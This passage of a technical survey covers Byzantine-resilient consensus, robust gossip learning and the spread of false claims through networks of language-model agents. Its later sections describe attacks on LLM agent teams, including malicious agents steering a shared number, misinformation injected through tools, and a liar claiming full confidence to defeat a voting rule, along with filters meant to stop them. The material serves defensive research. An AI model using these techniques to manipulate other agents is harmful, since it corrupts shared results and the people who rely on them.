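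A robot cannot compute λ2 from its own neighbours alone, and malicious robots can falsify the information it would need from others. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, therefore replace it with a condition that each robot can check by counting its neighbours. If every normal robot always has at least F + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours, W-MSR tolerates F malicious robots in total. This condition requires a very dense network. With 100 robots and F = 1, each normal robot needs 51 neighbours, while on the second-neighbour ring four are enough for the same guarantee.

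### Training a model without a central server

In decentralised machine learning, agents that each hold their own data work together to train one model that fits all of it. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its copy of the model's parameters to reduce the error on its own data, then averages them with its neighbours' copies. This averaging, called gossip, is the rule x − εLx from the first section, applied to lists of perhaps millions of numbers.

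Earlier sections required honest agents to stay within the range of their starting values when some agents are Byzantine. That requirement is impractical here because, in d dimensions, simple iterative methods need at least (d + 2)f + 1 agents to tolerate f Byzantine ones. With a 10,000-parameter model and one Byzantine agent, they would need at least 10,003 agents in total.

In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) set the easier goal of reducing the average squared distance between the honest agents' parameters and the average of their starting values. They call an algorithm "r-robust" on a graph if, after communication, this distance is at most r times what it was before, for some r below 1. A lower r is better, and the term is unrelated to r-robust graphs.

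Their results depend on two numbers, b and μ2. The first, b, is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest agent has, or the largest total weight of its links to them if links have unequal weights. The second, μ2, is the algebraic connectivity of the graph that remains after deleting the Byzantine agents.

### The limit 2b < μ2

Gaucher and colleagues prove that if 2b ≥ μ2, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement from b and μ2 alone. The proof uses three groups of m agents. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to k agents in each of the other groups. One whole group is Byzantine, but the honest agents don't know which.

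Suppose everyone in group 1 holds the value 0, group 2 reports 0 and group 3 reports 1. If group 3 is Byzantine, the honest agents already agree perfectly and any change would make things worse, so group 1 must stay at 0. Group 1 receives the same messages if group 2 is Byzantine instead, so it must stay at 0 in that case too.

Now let groups 1 and 2 be honest, with values 0 and 1. Group 3 reports 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. Neither honest group can move, by the argument just given, so the error never falls. Each honest agent has b = k Byzantine neighbours, and the graph formed by the two honest groups has μ2 = 2k, which is exactly the limit. Enlarging the groups gives every agent as many honest neighbours as we like without changing b or μ2.

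With m = 4 and k = 1, the honest agents form the "two groups" graph. Adding four Byzantine agents, each linked to one agent in each half, is enough to keep the halves from ever agreeing.

### A clipping rule that works when 4b < μ2

Gaucher and colleagues also propose a practical rule, CS₊. Each agent subtracts its own parameters from each neighbour's, and shortens any difference longer than the 2b-th longest to that length. It then adds up all the differences and moves its parameters by a small fraction η of the total.

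For example, with b = 1, an agent at 5 might have neighbours that report 4, 6, 7 and 90. The differences are −1, 1, 2 and 85. The second-largest in magnitude is 2, so the agent reduces 85 to 2. The differences now add up to 4, and with η = 1/8 the agent moves to 5.5. It would still move to 5.5 if the last neighbour reported 9,000 instead of 90.

At most b of the 2b longest differences come from Byzantine neighbours, so at least b come from honest ones. The strength of a false message is therefore limited by how far apart the honest agents really are, and it shrinks as they approach each other. Let V be the sum of the honest agents' squared deviations from their average, and S the sum of squared differences across honest links. If η is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest part, Gaucher and colleagues show that one step gives

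$$V_{\text{new}}\le V-\eta\left(1-\frac{4b}{\mu_2}\right)S$$

Since S is at least μ2V, disagreement shrinks at every step as long as 4b < μ2. The same bound holds for the squared distance from the average that the honest agents had before the step.

On a complete graph with f Byzantine agents among n, b = f and μ2 = n − f. The limit 2b < μ2 then requires fewer than one third of the agents to be Byzantine, which matches the classical theorem. The clipping rule's condition, 4b < μ2, requires fewer than one fifth.

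| Byzantine agents among eight, complete graph | μ2 | 2b | 4b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 4 | CS₊ is certain to improve the error |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | Not ruled out, but no guarantee for CS₊ |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 12 | No algorithm can guarantee an improvement |

With one bad agent and η = 1/7, a single step lowers the average squared error by at least 43%. Repeating the step brings the honest agents closer together, but each step can also shift their average a little. Over many steps, the total shift is guaranteed only to be at most 3.1 times the standard deviation of their starting values. A designer who needs the true average may therefore do better with fewer steps.

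A version of the rule with a better threshold would work for two bad agents, since it needs only 2b < μ2. But setting that threshold requires knowing which neighbours are honest. It is not known whether a practical rule can close the gap.

Malicious agents can also delay the others by withholding messages. To avoid waiting forever, an honest agent can update once at most b messages are missing. The proven condition for CS₊ then tightens to 8b < μ2, which on a complete graph means that fewer than one ninth of the agents can be malicious.

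### What the limit does not rule out

The impossibility result shows that the class of networks with given values of b and μ2 contains at least one network on which every algorithm fails. Other networks with the same values may be safe, as Gaucher and colleagues say and the small graphs confirm.

If one agent is Byzantine, the honest part has μ2 = 1.79 on the second-neighbour ring and 1.59 on the "two groups" graph. Both values are below 2b = 2, so μ2 gives no guarantee. But both graphs have κ = 4, so the agents can relay messages reliably, as in exact agreement. They can then communicate as if on a complete graph, where μ2 is 7 and clipping works. Relaying whole models would create far more traffic.

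The value of μ2 also depends on where the Byzantine agents are. If an outer agent of the star is Byzantine, the honest part is a smaller star with μ2 = 1. If the hub is Byzantine, the honest agents have no links to each other and μ2 = 0. A designer who doesn't know which agents will be Byzantine has to calculate μ2 for the worst placement, which means searching many possible sets of agents.

### Comparing the rules in experiments

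Several earlier rules fit the same framework. ClippedGossip, by He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, also shortens long differences, but its proven version requires knowing which agents are honest, and its practical version has no guarantee. Nearest Neighbour Averaging (NNA), used on a complete graph, drops the b neighbours whose values are farthest from the agent's own. Gaucher and colleagues extend it to other graphs and prove that it works when 8b < μ2. The guarantee for IOS, a third rule, weakens as the network grows. On a complete graph with 100 honest agents, it holds only up to about 1% Byzantine agents, compared with 20% for CS₊.

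To test the rules, Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that uses the graph's slowest mode. In a network with two dense halves, this mode is positive in one half and negative in the other, so the Byzantine agents push the halves apart. The honest agents formed two groups of 13, and each agent had eight links to the other group. This gives μ2 = 16, so CS₊ has a guarantee up to b = 3, and no algorithm can have one once b reaches 8.

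The agents learned to recognise handwritten digits over 300 rounds, with b varied from 1 to 11. The new attack did more damage to ClippedGossip, IOS and the extended NNA than two older attacks did, while CS₊ was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that the theory correctly predicts the order in which the rules break down. The digit experiments used only one random seed, so small differences between rules mean little. Separate tests of plain averaging used six seeds.

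### Choosing new neighbours at random

El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, criticise guarantees based on the honest part of the graph for depending so heavily on the attackers' positions. In their method, each agent requests parameters from s randomly chosen agents at every step, so an attacker can't choose a good position. Agents accept only the parameters they request, so attackers also can't flood everyone with false ones.

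The risk is now that an honest agent draws too many Byzantine agents in one sample. With 100 agents, ten of them Byzantine, and s = 15, an honest agent expects one or two Byzantine agents in its sample. But over 200 steps, El Mrini and colleagues plan for as many as seven in a single sample, which would make seven of the 16 sets of parameters Byzantine, counting the agent's own set. The sample size needs to grow only as the logarithm of the number of agents. In their simulations with 100,000 agents, 10% of them Byzantine, 30 random neighbours were enough to keep an honest majority in every sample for 200 steps.

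In an image-recognition test with 20 agents, three of them Byzantine, sampling six others gave about 75% accuracy, as good as contacting all 19. With the same number of messages, the method was also much more robust than CS₊-style clipping and other rules on fixed random graphs, especially when links were few. But it assumes that any agent can contact any other equally easily. Robots with short-range radios can't, so they still need methods for fixed graphs.

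*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) uses statistical tests to try to identify malicious neighbours and cut their links, instead of limiting their influence. The main requirement on the graph is then that the honest agents stay strongly connected after the cuts, which is much weaker than requiring a large μ2. However, the tests may also cut links between honest agents.

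*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) still relies on an eigenvalue gap like μ2, and bounds how much clipping can shrink it. If every honest message keeps at least a fraction c of its length after clipping, at least a fraction c of the gap remains. For example, if no honest message loses more than half its length, the gap shrinks by at most half.

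## When extra links spread errors

Links carry mistakes as well as corrections, and when agents repeat what they hear, one agent's mistake can spread to all of them. This is a particular concern for agents built on language models, which may repeat each other's claims without checking them. The measures κ, r and λ2 don't reflect this risk, because adding a link never lowers them. The spectral radius ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, helps predict when a false claim will start to multiply, and adding a link to a connected graph always raises it.

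### From one mistake to many

Suppose an agent that holds a false claim exposes each neighbour to it τ times on average before someone corrects the agent, and each exposure leads to adoption with probability q. While few agents hold the claim, each holder produces an average of 7qτ new holders on the complete graph of eight and 2qτ on the ring. Each round produces more new holders than the last if this number is above 1, and the claim dies out if it is below 1.

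On the star, the hub produces 7qτ new holders, but each outer agent produces only qτ, because it can pass the claim only to the hub. Over two rounds the number of holders grows by a factor of 7(qτ)², which is √7·qτ, or 2.65qτ, per round. On any graph, one round multiplies the list of expected new holders by qτA, so over many rounds the growth per round settles at qτρ. The claim multiplies when

$$q\,\tau\,\rho>1$$

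The ring has ρ = 2, the star 2.65, both graphs with 16 links 4, and the complete graph 7.

This condition comes from the study of epidemics. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the standard version, in which an infection dies out if the chance of passing it along a link, divided by the chance of recovery, is below 1/ρ. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) show in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* that ρ is the only property of the graph that matters in a wide range of epidemic models, whether recovery brings no immunity, as they assume for flu, or lifelong immunity, as with mumps.

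Crossing the threshold does not always lead to a large outbreak. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, study agents that try once to infect each neighbour and can never catch the infection again. On a ring, the infection spreads in two directions and stops in each at the first failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, then 0.8ρ = 1.6, which is above the threshold of 1, but on average only about nine agents ever catch the infection, however long the ring is.

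Below the threshold, how far an infection spreads can depend heavily on where it starts. On a star with 10,000 outer agents, ρ is 100. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.009, the product of ρ and this probability is 0.9, which is below the threshold. The infection reaches 91 agents on average if it starts at the hub, but fewer than two if it starts at an outer agent.

### How many links an accurate vote needs

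If spread were the only concern, the safest network would have no links. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, therefore combine the epidemic condition with a minimum number of links for accuracy. In their model, an agent can be in one of four states with respect to a false claim:

- **Susceptible:** it has neither the claim nor a correction in view.
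- **Exposed:** it has received the claim but has not repeated it.
- **Infectious:** it states or uses the claim as true.
- **Corrected:** it rejects the claim and still has the correcting evidence.

An exposed agent adopts the claim at rate σ or rejects it at rate ν. An infectious agent is corrected at rate γ. Susceptible agents can also check the facts in advance, at rate v, and corrected agents lose the correction at rate ω. If a holder exposes each neighbour at rate a, the two quantities in the spread condition are

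$$q=\frac{\omega}{v+\omega}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sigma+\nu},\qquad \tau=\frac{a}{\gamma}$$

The value of q is the share of agents without a correction before the claim appears, multiplied by the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. If half of the agents already have a correction and two thirds of exposed agents adopt the claim, then q = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

Niu and colleagues model accuracy with a simple majority vote. Each agent counts its own opinion and one from each neighbour. All opinions are independent and equally likely to be right, and the agent breaks ties at random. The table applies this model to the eight-agent graphs, with opinions that are right 65% of the time and qτ = 0.2.

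| Graph | ρ | Spread factor qτρ | Accuracy of the agent with the fewest links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.40 | 72% |
| Star | 2.65 | 0.53 | 65% |
| Two groups | 4 | 0.80 | 76% |
| Second-neighbour ring | 4 | 0.80 | 76% |
| Complete graph | 7 | 1.40 | 80% |

The star does worse than the ring on both counts. Each of its outer agents votes on only two opinions, and with ties broken at random, that vote is no more accurate than a single opinion. In general, a vote on an even number of opinions is no more accurate than a vote on one fewer. Giving every agent five links instead of four would therefore raise the spread factor from 0.8 to 1 without making the vote more accurate.

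### When no network is both accurate and safe

Let k* be the smallest number of neighbours that gives an agent the required accuracy. Niu and colleagues prove that the spread factor is at least qτk* on any undirected graph where every agent has at least k* links. This holds because ρ is never below the average number of links per agent, which is never below the minimum.

If qτk* is 1 or more, every network that is accurate enough also lets false claims multiply. If it is below 1, a connected network in which every agent has exactly k* links meets both requirements, provided that such a network exists, and it has the lowest spread factor of all sufficiently accurate networks. More generally, when all agents have the same number of links k, the acceptable range is

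$$k^*\le k<\frac{1}{q\tau}$$

In one example, 32 agents hold opinions that are each right 65% of the time, and the target is 90% accuracy. A majority vote is right 88.7% of the time with 15 opinions and 90.1% with 17, so k* = 16. With τ = 0.12, the outcome depends on how readily agents adopt claims.

| Chance of adoption q | Spread factor at k* = 16 | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
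|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

The range closes at q = 0.52, but small gains in accuracy can reopen it because k* falls quickly as individual opinions improve. If opinions are right 70% of the time instead of 65%, nine are enough to reach the 90% target, so k* drops from 16 to 8. The spread factor is then only 0.64, even with q = 2/3.

### The argument for sparse networks

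These results give an argument for using few links, which rests on four premises:

1. Agents sometimes make false claims, and agents that read them may repeat them.
2. Each link carries a fixed amount of exposure, however many links the sender has.
3. An exposed agent is equally likely to adopt the claim in a dense network and in a sparse one.
4. Once an agent has k* neighbours, it is accurate enough.

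If all four are true, a designer should give each agent about k* links. In the 32-agent example, going from 16 links to 30 raises the vote's accuracy from 90% to 96% but nearly doubles the spread factor.

The fourth premise depends on agents having independent opinions. Agents that run on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. If they all give the same wrong answer on 11% of questions, a majority vote cannot reach 90% accuracy, however many neighbours each agent has. The third premise fails for agents that wait for confirmation. For example, an agent that follows W-MSR with F = 1 ignores an extreme value that only one neighbour reports. More links may even help such agents by providing more values from honest neighbours to counter a false one.

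The second premise matters most because it makes the spread factor rise with the number of links. The premise is plausible for a group chat, where everyone reads every message in full, but less so when agents talk one to one and have limited time.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose instead that each holder divides a total exposure budget b equally among its neighbours. It then produces qb new holders on average, whether it has two neighbours or thirty. Niu and colleagues prove that the spread factor equals qb on every graph where each agent can send to at least one other, including directed and irregular graphs, so the number of links does not affect the threshold.

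In *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009) had already found this for infections that spread through one random contact per step. Their model also covers the cases in between, where each infected agent makes several random contacts per step and may contact the same neighbour more than once. The table gives the number that replaces ρ in the threshold.

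| Graph | One contact per step | Four contacts per step | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1.88 | 2 |
| Star | 1 | 1.79 | 2.65 |
| Two groups, second-neighbour ring | 1 | 2.73 | 4 |
| Complete graph | 1 | 3.22 | 7 |

When agents contact all their neighbours, the complete graph's number is 75% higher than that of the graphs with 16 links. When agents are limited to four contacts, it is only 18% higher, and the star's number drops below the ring's because the star's hub can no longer reach everyone in one step.

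A limit on reading has the same effect as a limit on sending. If each agent divides a fixed amount of attention among the messages it receives, adding neighbours does not increase the total influence on it. Language models can read many messages at once, so whether the total influence on them stays fixed or grows with the number of neighbours is an empirical question.

### The 21,000 simulated runs

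Niu and colleagues simulated their model on networks of 32 agents with between 8 and 30 links each. They tried three values of q and both assumptions about exposure, with 500 runs for each of the 42 combinations. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim.

With fixed exposure per link and q = 1/3, increasing the links per agent from 16 to 30 raised the share of runs with outbreaks from 4.6% to 19.6% and the spread factor from 0.64 to 1.20. In a network of this size, a spread factor below 1 makes an outbreak less likely but does not rule it out. With q = 2/3, the same increase in links raised the share of runs with outbreaks from 26.6% to 58.4%.

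With a fixed budget and q = 2/3, the spread factor was 1.2 at every number of links, but the outbreak rate varied between 15.8% and 28.2%. The graph can affect how far a claim spreads even when it doesn't affect the threshold. These runs follow the model's own rules, so they show how well the threshold describes a small network, not whether real agents behave like the model.

### Six agents with a displayed rule

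Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of grok-4.3, a language model from xAI. Each agent had two links (a ring), four links, or five links (a complete graph). In each of 36 invented two-answer tasks, one agent started with a false answer and passed it to all its neighbours.

| Links per agent | Average number of neighbours adopting in the first round | Share of exposed neighbours adopting |
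|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 |

These results follow almost entirely from the experiment's design, so they are not strong evidence for sparse networks. Each agent had a private source with the correct answer and a displayed reliability of 74, 78, 80, 82, 86 or 90%. The prompt listed the neighbour's false report as 80% reliable. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the rule of trusting the source with the higher listed reliability, and answered that it was unsure when the two were equal.

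Only the agents with the two weakest sources could adopt the false answer, so on average a third of exposed neighbours did. With two, four and five neighbours, that gives 2/3, 4/3 and 5/3 adoptions, exactly as in the table. The experiment confirms that the model applied the rule consistently on all three graphs, and that more neighbours then meant more adoptions. But it doesn't test whether agents believe false claims that carry no reliability score, or whether they pay less attention to each message when they receive many. The second premise was part of the set-up, since every neighbour received the full message.

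In 12 of the tasks, the agents continued until the claim stopped spreading. On average, it reached 20% of the other agents on the ring and 33% on both denser graphs. That 33% was the highest average possible, because the claim had reached every agent whose source was weak enough.

### Exposure per link in other experiments

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether exposure per link is fixed. The researchers inserted a random codeword into one agent's messages in networks of five language-model agents, and recorded over five rounds which agents repeated it. They then estimated the chance that the codeword would pass along a link in one round.

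This chance was 0.67 on a star and 0.37 on a complete graph, whereas fixed exposure per link would make it the same on every graph. The complete graph has twice the star's ρ (4 compared with 2), but the product of ρ and the chance per link was only about 10% higher (1.48 compared with 1.34). These results are much closer to a fixed budget than to fixed exposure. The estimates are rough because each comes from only four points on a curve that quickly approached 100%. The test also measured repetition of a meaningless codeword, which is different from believing a claim.

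Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found a similar pattern in attacks on networks of six agents. The estimated reproduction number, which indicates self-sustaining spread above 1, was 0.86 on a ring and 1.13 on a complete graph. That is an increase of about 31%, while ρ increases by 150%, from 2 to 5. A network with hubs had the highest reproduction number, 1.21, although the complete graph has the highest ρ of any six-agent graph. In Jamshidi's model, the chance that one agent adopts another's claim also depends on the sender's confidence and how much the two disagree, so links differ in strength.

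When links differ in strength, a matrix of measured influences can replace the adjacency matrix. *Contagion Networks* (2026) did this for the preferences language models show when judging each other's work. Every entry in the matrix was below 1, but its spectral radius was 1.296, so preferences could still grow stronger. The strongest influence between models was only 0.163, so the radius probably comes mostly from how firmly models keep their own earlier preferences.

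### Where the spectral radius misleads

A one-way chain has ρ = 0 because no message can return to an agent that has already passed it on. Under the epidemic condition, a false claim should therefore die out. But in an experiment by Xie and colleagues, a codeword reached 92% of the agents on such a chain. ρ describes whether a claim can multiply indefinitely, but in a small team a claim can reach everyone in a single pass.

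Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found a spectral radius that predicted errors in the wrong direction. They did not use the adjacency matrix. They divided each agent's influence equally among its links, giving a matrix P, and then added up the effects over one step, two steps and so on:

$$M=I+0.9P+0.9^2P^2+\dots$$

The spectral radius of M is 1 for a one-way chain and 10 for the other two team structures tested, a star and a mesh, so it predicts the least error on the chain. But over 100 runs of a 12-step calculation on each structure, the chain's total error was about 1.7 times that of the other two.

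Their explanation is that every agent adds small mistakes. The chain passes these on, while the other structures combine the work of four agents at each step. Averaging four independent errors halves their typical size, which would predict a ratio of 2, fairly close to what they observed. The test is effectively a single comparison, since the other two structures had the same spectral radius, and in that comparison the chain also used fewer agents per step. The result doesn't contradict the epidemic condition, which describes how one false claim spreads. But it is evidence against removing links when most errors are new and independent, because links also let agents average those errors out.

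In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how errors and correct answers spread through a team of six GPT-3.5 agents. They made one agent give a wrong answer to each of 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, and checked whether the team's answer changed. For another 500 questions that the team had got wrong, they gave one agent the right answer.

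A wrong answer had up to 19% less effect on a chain than on the densest network, but a right answer had 10.5% more effect on the densest network. The team was most accurate with a moderate number of links. This is the best evidence here for an intermediate optimum, but it doesn't support the epidemic threshold as the reason, because messages only moved forwards and ρ was therefore zero on every network.

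Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around agents that often make mistakes. This is more specific than a rule about the total number of links, but the designer has to know which agents are accurate on a given question. Shen and colleagues train a neural network to estimate this for each question.

### Containing errors without removing links

A designer can also reduce q or τ and leave the graph as it is, so that every link can still carry correct information. In the 32-agent example with q = 2/3, correcting agents twice as fast halves τ and lowers the spread factor at 16 links from 1.28 to 0.64.

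Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, checks them against claims it has already confirmed, and sends false ones back for correction. In a test with a star of four agents, the fastest version lowered the estimated chance of a false claim passing along a link from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that ended up with the claim fell from 80% to 18%. The estimates still put the network above the threshold, because the recovery rate was close to zero. The filter seems to have worked by slowing the claim enough that the task ended before the claim spread far.

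Detecting false claims helps little unless the filter also blocks them. With the blocking step turned off, only 3.1% of runs ended without a false result, compared with 2.2% without any defence. The strictest version of the filter prevented a false result in 94% of runs and the fastest in 89%, but the strictest used 2.7 times as much text per successful task.

Another option is to isolate agents. Prakash and colleagues recommend removing those whose loss lowers ρ the most. These may include agents that have few links but connect otherwise separate groups. On the star, isolating the hub lowers ρ from 2.65 to 0 but also cuts the other agents off from each other. In tests by Jamshidi, the strictest rule for isolating unreliable agents removed nearly two of the six agents on average. It allowed the fewest false claims, but accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 86.7% under a milder rule that removed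 1.2 on average.

Isolating only the original attacker may be too late to stop false information from spreading. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents the attacker had already persuaded kept spreading it after the attacker was gone. The paper's defence keeps the network's links, but replaces attackers with copies of trustworthy agents and has a language model clean up the replies of persuaded agents. For attacks through the agents' software tools, this defence cut the success rate after three rounds from 67.5% to 2.1%, while a defence that looks only for attackers cut it to 13.1%. On mathematics questions, the attack success rate was 6.7% with either defence.

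## Agreement among language-model agents

The theorems on agreement assume that every normal agent follows a fixed rule. An agent built on a language model instead reads its neighbours' messages and writes a reply, and prompting it to seek agreement can't guarantee any particular update. The agents may therefore fail to agree even when the graph meets every condition in the theorems. Three studies from 2026 tested how often this happens and whether filtering the messages before the model reads them helps.

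### Choosing a number together

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, and each received messages from all the others. In every round, an agent saw a summary of the previous round, proposed a number with a short justification, and voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

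A fixed rule solves this problem in one round. Every agent receives the same list of numbers, so they all agree if each adopts the middle one (or the lower of the two middle ones). The language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs, although none of these runs included a malicious agent. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention that malicious agents might be present, and in 59.1% when it did.

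No number was better than any other, so these figures measure agreement alone, not the quality of the result.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four disruptive agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each count. They call the disruptive agents Byzantine, but each sent the same message to everyone, so they were malicious agents in the sense used earlier. A single one made the success rate collapse. The honest agents mostly ran out of time without settling on a number, and rarely settled on a bad one.

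The graph does not explain these failures. With up to three malicious agents, the group still satisfies n ≥ 3f + 1, and the middle-value rule would still bring the honest agents to a common value within their own range. The voting rule may explain some of the failures. If one malicious agent never votes to stop, six of the eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round, and if three or four malicious agents never do, all eight must.

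### Filtering before the model reads

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, dropped the vote and ran the game for a fixed number of rounds. They used 15 honest agents on a complete graph, all running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They prompted some malicious agents to push the group towards 0 and others to push it towards 50. With 15 honest agents, n ≥ 3f + 1 holds for up to seven malicious ones, but agreement often failed with far fewer.

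An added filter, written as ordinary code, sorted the proposals and removed the f lowest and f highest before the model saw the rest. When f equaled the true number of malicious agents, the honest agents agreed in nearly all of the 30 trials at each setting. The table gives results from smaller tests, with ten trials per entry, at three values of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

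| Temperature | No malicious agents | Two, no filter | Two, filter | Four, no filter | Four, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Success rates without the filter are very noisy. With two malicious agents, they ranged from 20% to 70% across other sets of ten trials, and more rounds did not consistently raise them. The filter's effect is too large to be noise, but its exact success rate is uncertain, since even 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 89%.

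The filter kept working with more than seven malicious agents. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some attack succeeds beyond that limit. The malicious agents in this experiment didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, which it is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who proposes values inside the honest range could evade it. Under W-MSR, the filtering rule from earlier sections, such an attacker can't prevent agreement on a sufficiently robust graph because the averaging step still pulls the agents together, but agreement isn't guaranteed when the agents are language models.

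In another test, with no malicious agents, the filter removed six values from each end of the list of 15 proposals, and agreement rose from 60% to 100%. This left the model with only the three middle values, so much of the filter's benefit may come from making the choice easier for honest agents rather than from excluding malicious ones.

### A graph with fewer links

Anand and Pappas also tested a graph that isn't complete. They checked every possible division of the agents and confirmed that the graph meets the partition condition of Vaidya, Tseng and Liang for up to four Byzantine agents but not for five. Even without a filter, agreement was high with up to four malicious agents and fell with more. Filtering did at least as well within that limit but added little.

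The match with the theoretical limit is suggestive, but the theorem applies to agents that filter and then average. Agents that do not filter would probably do worse on any graph as malicious agents are added.

Anand and Pappas suggest that filtering helps less when the graph is already more robust, but this can't fully explain the results, because unfiltered agents did badly on the complete graph, which is at least as r-robust as any other graph with the same number of agents. Perhaps small models reconcile shorter lists of proposals more easily. This would also fit the decline that Berdoz and colleagues found in larger groups.

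### Stronger models and clustered graphs

Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters are weak by current standards, so some of these failures may disappear with stronger models. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) compared six open models with GPT-5.6-sol in a harder game without malicious agents. Thirty-six agents had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. In most games, half preferred red and half preferred blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group chose the other, and nothing if the group failed to agree.

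Agents running the open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games, and those running GPT-5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180. Model size alone does not explain the difference, because when every message reached the whole network, agents running the smallest Qwen model agreed in all 30 games on a network with hubs, while those running two larger Qwen models never did. The table shows how many of 30 games ended in agreement for GPT-5.6-sol.

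| Graph on 36 agents | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Network with hubs | 28 | 30 |
| Small-world network | 23 | 30 |
| Nine groups of four, joined in a ring | 0 | 18 |

GPT-5.6-sol usually followed the majority of its neighbours. In the clustered graph, most of an agent's neighbours belong to its own group, so once a group agrees internally, its agents have little reason to change. W-MSR reaches a similar deadlock on the "two groups" graph. Messages helped because agents described what they could see beyond the recipient's neighbours, much as relays give filtering agents information from beyond their neighbours.

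Better models therefore reduce the problem, but the graph still matters. Group size may also remain a limit. In simulations in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), more capable models could coordinate in larger groups, but each model had a critical group size beyond which coordination did not emerge.

### Trusting the most confident agent

When agents answer questions instead of choosing arbitrary numbers, they can weight each answer by how likely it is to be right. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule of this kind, CP-WBFT. Each agent gives an answer with a confidence score and adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The group then selects the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters. The score comes either from asking the model how confident it is or from a small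 classifier applied to the model's internal activations.

Zheng and colleagues tested seven agents, six of which they call Byzantine, and report reliable results far beyond the classical limit of one third. But the six were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside the stronger GPT-4o-mini. They followed the protocol and did not lie about their confidence. For each dataset, the researchers also chose ten questions that strong models tend to get right and weak ones wrong. The experiment shows that the rule can find the one agent that knows the answer, but not that it can withstand six agents that lie.

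With the classifier, all seven agents ended with the right answer on the complete graph, compared with three (43%) on a chain and two (29%) on a star whose hub was a weak model. These counts match the number of agents that the strong agent can reach directly, counting itself, if it sits between the ends of the chain or at an outer node of the star.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

A liar can defeat CP-WBFT by claiming complete confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, therefore have each agent judge its neighbours' answers itself. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

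1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each answer it receives, using a prompt that tells the model to solve the problem independently and compare.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It gives the model its own answer and the remaining ones with their scores, and asks for a revised answer.

Suppose F = 2 and an agent scores its own answer at 0.6 and its neighbours' answers at 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It discards the answers scored 0.3 and 0.1. If it scores its own answer at 0.2 instead, it discards only the one scored 0.1. Unlike W-MSR, which filters both ends of the range, SAC filters only the bottom, because a high score is supposed to mean a better answer.

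In this method, each agent makes one model call at the start and two in every round. Seven agents running for six rounds therefore make 91 calls, compared with seven if each answers once.

### Two properties that fall short of the classical theorem

Lee and colleagues count an agent as Byzantine if it attacks the others or if it follows the protocol but gives unreliable answers, and they count the remaining agents as reliable. They assume that each reliable agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours and that the graph is (F + 1)-robust. From these assumptions, they derive two properties.

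The first concerns the scores. Let s_ij be the score that agent i gives to agent j's answer. For every neighbour k whose answer agent i keeps,

$$s_{ik}\ \ge\ \min_{j\ \text{reliable}} s_{ij}$$

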